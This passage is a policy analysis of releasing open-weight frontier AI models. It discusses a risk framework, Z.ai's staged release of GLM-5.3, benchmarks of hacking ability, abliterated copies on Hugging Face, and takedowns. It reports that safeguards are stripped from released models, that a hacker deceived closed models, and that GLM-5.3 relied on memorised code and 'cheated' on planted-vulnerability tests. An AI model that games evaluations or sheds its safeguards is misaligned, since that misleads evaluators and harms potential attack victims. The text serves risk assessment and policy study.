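In a staged release, the developer moves through some of these options in order and tests the model along the way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes publication as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. The developer also can't reliably repair a released model, since people have to choose to install a safer version and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

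When developers let only approved recipients download a model's weights, it is hard to prevent leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. If 100 organisations receive a model and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Controlled downloads therefore suit weights whose publication the developer could tolerate, or a very short list of recipients with good security.

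### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which published it together in November 2026. Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.ai. The framework is voluntary and covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in areas such as hacking and biology. It sorts them into three zones:

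- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and keep track of the effects as best it can.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits access to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offers it through an API while it decides about the weights.
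- Red: the model has crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of danger in hacking or biology. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

A model is green only if the risk from its modified versions is also acceptable, including copies "uncensored" or fine-tuned for harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider fine-tuning, merging, steering, direct edits to the weights and compression. Supporters of judging a release by its edited copies ask for much the same thing, and here a leading open-weight developer has endorsed it.

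The framework also recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a closed model becomes too dangerous to offer at 60. If an attacker could add 10 points to an open model by fine-tuning it, a developer who tests only the unmodified version should set the limit at 50. Tse and colleagues would also leave a margin because people run open models without supervision, and a single release reaches everyone from casual users to teams with a developer's resources. A skilled team can also strip the safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't do it themselves.

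A developer who tests a modified copy has to avoid counting the same danger twice. If the copy scores 60 and 10 of those points come from the modification, comparing it with a threshold lowered to 50 to allow for the modification would count those points again. Tse and colleagues avoid this by applying the lower threshold to the model as released. They don't say how much lower it should be.

The framework doesn't give a formula for the zones either. Developers are supposed to weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore be red today and yellow once companies have better defences. That is sensible, but it relies heavily on the judgement of a company that wants to release its product. The framework recommends its most intensive evaluation, with an outside audit, for open models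 that are more capable than the best closed ones. Open models that only match the best closed ones need standard evaluations, and those well below that level need less. An open-weight developer that stays a few months behind could avoid the most intensive evaluation and the audit indefinitely, even as its models become much more dangerous.

If a model turns out to be red after its release, the framework relies mostly on hosting platforms and the businesses that deploy models.

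### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. At first, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Cornelißen reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

Z.ai's own figures explain its caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4. Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at turning them into working attacks. It scored slightly higher on CyberGym than the closed models Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but trailed both on ExploitBench.

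Z.ai called these abilities "emergent" and said they had developed faster than it expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks. Both accounts can be true if the model's skill at attacking grew more than Z.ai intended. Still, a developer that trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to get better at exploiting them. Z.ai could have prevented some of the danger more reliably by changing the training than by delaying the release.

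The delay was meant to give Z.ai time to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. When the security company Irregular tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks, the model refused none of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Since GLM-5.3 did refuse most plainly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, its safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the model is doing. Without results from before the delay, outsiders can't tell how much the extra two weeks improved the safeguards.

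Defenders also had only two weeks to fix the security flaws the model could find. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access. The first two weeks fit the yellow zone, but the full download that followed belongs in the green zone, where the developer must also judge the risk from uncensored copies acceptable. Z.ai acknowledged at the announcement that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the model, but that doesn't show that the modifications would be tolerable. The framework came out after the release and doesn't place GLM-5.3 in any zone, so the company's next release will be a fairer test of whether it follows its own advice.

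### What Meta, OpenAI and governments do

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 ruled out releasing a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, unless Meta could first reduce the risk. If a model could uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped. That is a good reason to put most of the effort into the release decision.

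OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss went further than a written policy by measuring what a modified copy could do. The company then compared the results with the high-risk threshold it uses for closed models. This comparison accounts for changes to the model but adds no margin for the lack of supervision after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These registration requirements have no end date, whereas Z.ai's limits on GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks. Such requirements can last only while the developer keeps the weights private.

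The US government has relied on voluntary checks. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't let the government block a release, and they didn't bind other developers such as Z.ai. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became available for anyone to download. The assessment could still warn defenders, but it came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to release them.

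The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models. By August 2026, according to Axios, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate such models as they began to rival closed ones.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't clearly cover someone who publishes weights for others to download. Guidance from the national standards committee TC260 addresses open models more directly. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, developers and open-source communities should agree on common rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model. The guidance would not have required Z.ai to withhold GLM-5.3, and someone who abliterates a model in another country can ignore a list of prohibited uses.

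### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have estimated how many months open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The lag indicates how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does.

| Tester | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
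|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same 70 tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | An attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The differences may come partly from the kind of task. AISI's individual tasks each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Its simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Open models may therefore catch up on individual skills sooner than on the planning and persistence that a long attack needs. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it thinks its setup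 slightly understated the open models' abilities.

GLM-5.3 showed a similar weakness on long attacks in Irregular's tests. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In one of these, it broke into an application and used it to reach internal services. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though the tests were not identical.

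Some tests may make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one and spot the change. That wouldn't help it find a real flaw that was always in the public code, because the memorised version would contain the same flaw. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it isn't a reason to discount only GLM-5.3's results.

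Price also affects what attackers can do, because they can run many attempts and need only one to succeed. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 runs with DeepSeek therefore cost as much as one with Claude. But DeepSeek was clearly less capable on these long attacks, and the extra attempts might not make up for that.

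None of these estimates directly measures marginal risk, which depends on what attackers could already use. Cheap edits also don't account for all of the added danger. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, and that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's. Abliteration can add little when a model already doesn't refuse such tasks, so most of the extra risk from such a model comes from publishing its weights at all. Cheap edits would matter more if the developer had trained the model to refuse these tasks reliably.

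Publishing the weights has benefits as well as that risk. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the breach it disclosed in July 2026. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions, and that analysing it meant submitting large amounts of real attack data. Axios reported that the guardrails of closed models hindered this work. Hugging Face, which published Boudier's piece, has an obvious interest in open models, but investigators still have good reason to keep one ready for analysing a break-in.

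### Edited copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024, according to a report carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2026). Abliterated models also outnumbered models with safeguards removed by other methods. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but it covers a wider set of tags, so the two figures don't show how much the number grew between May and July. Both count uploads, and several uploads can contain the same edited model in different formats.

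Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It leaves room for models that have only lost their refusals, since novelists and security testers may also want them. A model's intended purpose is hard to judge because models with the same abilities can come with very different descriptions.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. In November the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted some conditions, and claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts also advertised models for offensive security. One uploader claimed to have tested a copy by having it generate ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Hugging Face didn't respond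 when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

With so few public explanations, it is hard to tell whether the company applied a consistent rule. If it acts mainly on uploaders' descriptions of their models, uploaders can keep a file online by changing its description. A rule based on what a model does would be harder to evade, but it would take more work to apply and would probably catch many copies used for legitimate research.

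Experts disagree about whether platforms should distribute models with their safeguards removed. Andrew Arditi, who led the original work on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing the modified models to everyone is a further step that platforms should reconsider. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face complicates the decision, because Nvidia organised the industry letter against restrictions on open models.

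### Paid access to edited models

A company can also run an edited model on its own servers and charge people to use it. SC Media reported in September 2026 that one such service had launched without robust identity checks. Some security companies thought it would be useful for testing their clients' defences, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves.

Such a service restores some of the controls that are lost when users download a model. The operator can see prompts, limit each customer's usage and close accounts. It could also ask security testers to prove that they have permission to attack a system. An operator that markets its service as unrestricted has little commercial reason to do any of this, so pressure would have to come from regulators or from companies it depends on, such as cloud providers and payment processors.

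404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models that imitate real people after payment processors pressured it. People had used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Payment processors could put the same pressure on a paid service for edited language models, but a hobbyist who uploads a free file doesn't need a payment processor.

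### The misuse seen so far

There is little public evidence of serious attacks with edited open models. In October 2026 Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The table lists some of the better-known cases of AI misuse or harm and the models involved.

| Case | Models involved | Role of edited open models |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | None; the hacker deceived closed models |
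| Breach of Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026 | OpenAI's models | None reported |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August 2026 | Open-source AI agents | None reported |
| Sexual images of real people, reported in 2025 | Open image models | Central, but mostly through further training |

The attack on Taiwan's government comes closest to the feared scenario. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents. But open-source agents can run on closed models, and the report doesn't say that anyone had edited the model behind these agents. The report also came out before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

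Later reports haven't overturned Lambert's point. AsiaOne's coverage of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities at the end of October relied on controlled tests. In November Stokel-Walker argued that the dangers of uncensored models "aren't hypothetical", but he cited Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 rather than a real attack. He would presumably have cited an attack if he had known of one.

The lack of publicly confirmed attacks using GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that the model is harmless, because it hasn't been available for long. If criminals used it for an attack serious enough to make the news once every three months on average, the chance of no such attack in the first six weeks would still be about 63% (e^(−6/13), counting three months as 13 weeks). If investigators could identify the model in only one out of five such attacks, the chance of no publicly confirmed case would rise to about 91%.

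Investigators may well miss most misuse of edited open models. A company that runs a closed model keeps records of its customers' requests, so it can find abuse and report it publicly. Someone who runs an edited open model on rented hardware leaves no such record with the developer. The victim sees the intrusion, and perhaps some of the attack code, but usually can't query the model that wrote it. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

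Even so, if open models had caused a large and sudden rise in damage, some evidence of it should have appeared, whichever model investigators blamed. Lambert has better reason to doubt an immediate catastrophe than to conclude that the added risk is small. Incident reports would provide better evidence if they routinely recorded which AI tools the attackers used and whether investigators know this or are guessing.

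The sexual images are different because reporters could find both the harm and the tools. People made most of the tools by fine-tuning an image model on photographs of a particular person, so they aren't cheap edits in the sense used here. But the case still shows how a platform handles modified models once it knows people are using them to hurt others.

### What takedowns achieve

After Civitai's ban, users re-uploaded much of the banned collection, more than 5,000 models, to Hugging Face. In July 2025, Transformer reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models they had found for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company removed some but left others online, and it didn't ban the prolific uploaders the reporters had named.

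A removal has a lasting effect only if the host finds new copies quickly. The share of time a model is available is

days online / (days online + days offline)

If a host takes 30 days to notice and remove each copy of a model, and someone uploads a replacement one day later, people can download the model 97% of the time. If removal takes two days and replacement takes five, the share falls to 29%. Banning accounts could delay replacements, because a banned uploader has to start again without followers or a reputation.

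New uncensored copies are hard to find automatically, because a trivial change defeats a hash check and comparing weights doesn't distinguish them from harmless fine-tunes. The host would have to test each suspicious model on some harmful requests, which is expensive for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

Taking down a stripped copy can stop a casual user who couldn't make one, especially when the model is small enough to run at home. It does much less to stop someone who can pay for the data-centre hardware needed to run GLM-5.3, because making another edit would add only modestly to their costs. A criminal group could also keep a private copy off hosting platforms.

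A platform could instead leave edited models online and check who downloads them. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to distribution platforms once the developer has published the weights. This would preserve access for security testers and researchers, and give investigators leads after an attack. The uploader of one abliterated GLM-5.3 requires users to accept a list of conditions, which is a much weaker control because anyone can click to accept. But even a strict identity check on edited copies is easy to avoid while anyone can download the original and edit it. Extending the check to the original would prevent this on one platform, but it would turn a public release into a controlled download and would not affect copies already in circulation.

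Platforms can do more about the sexual images, because each model imitates a particular person, whose name is often in the model's description. A host can search for the name, and the person has a strong claim to have the model removed. Someone who still has the photographs can train another model, but fewer strangers will find it.
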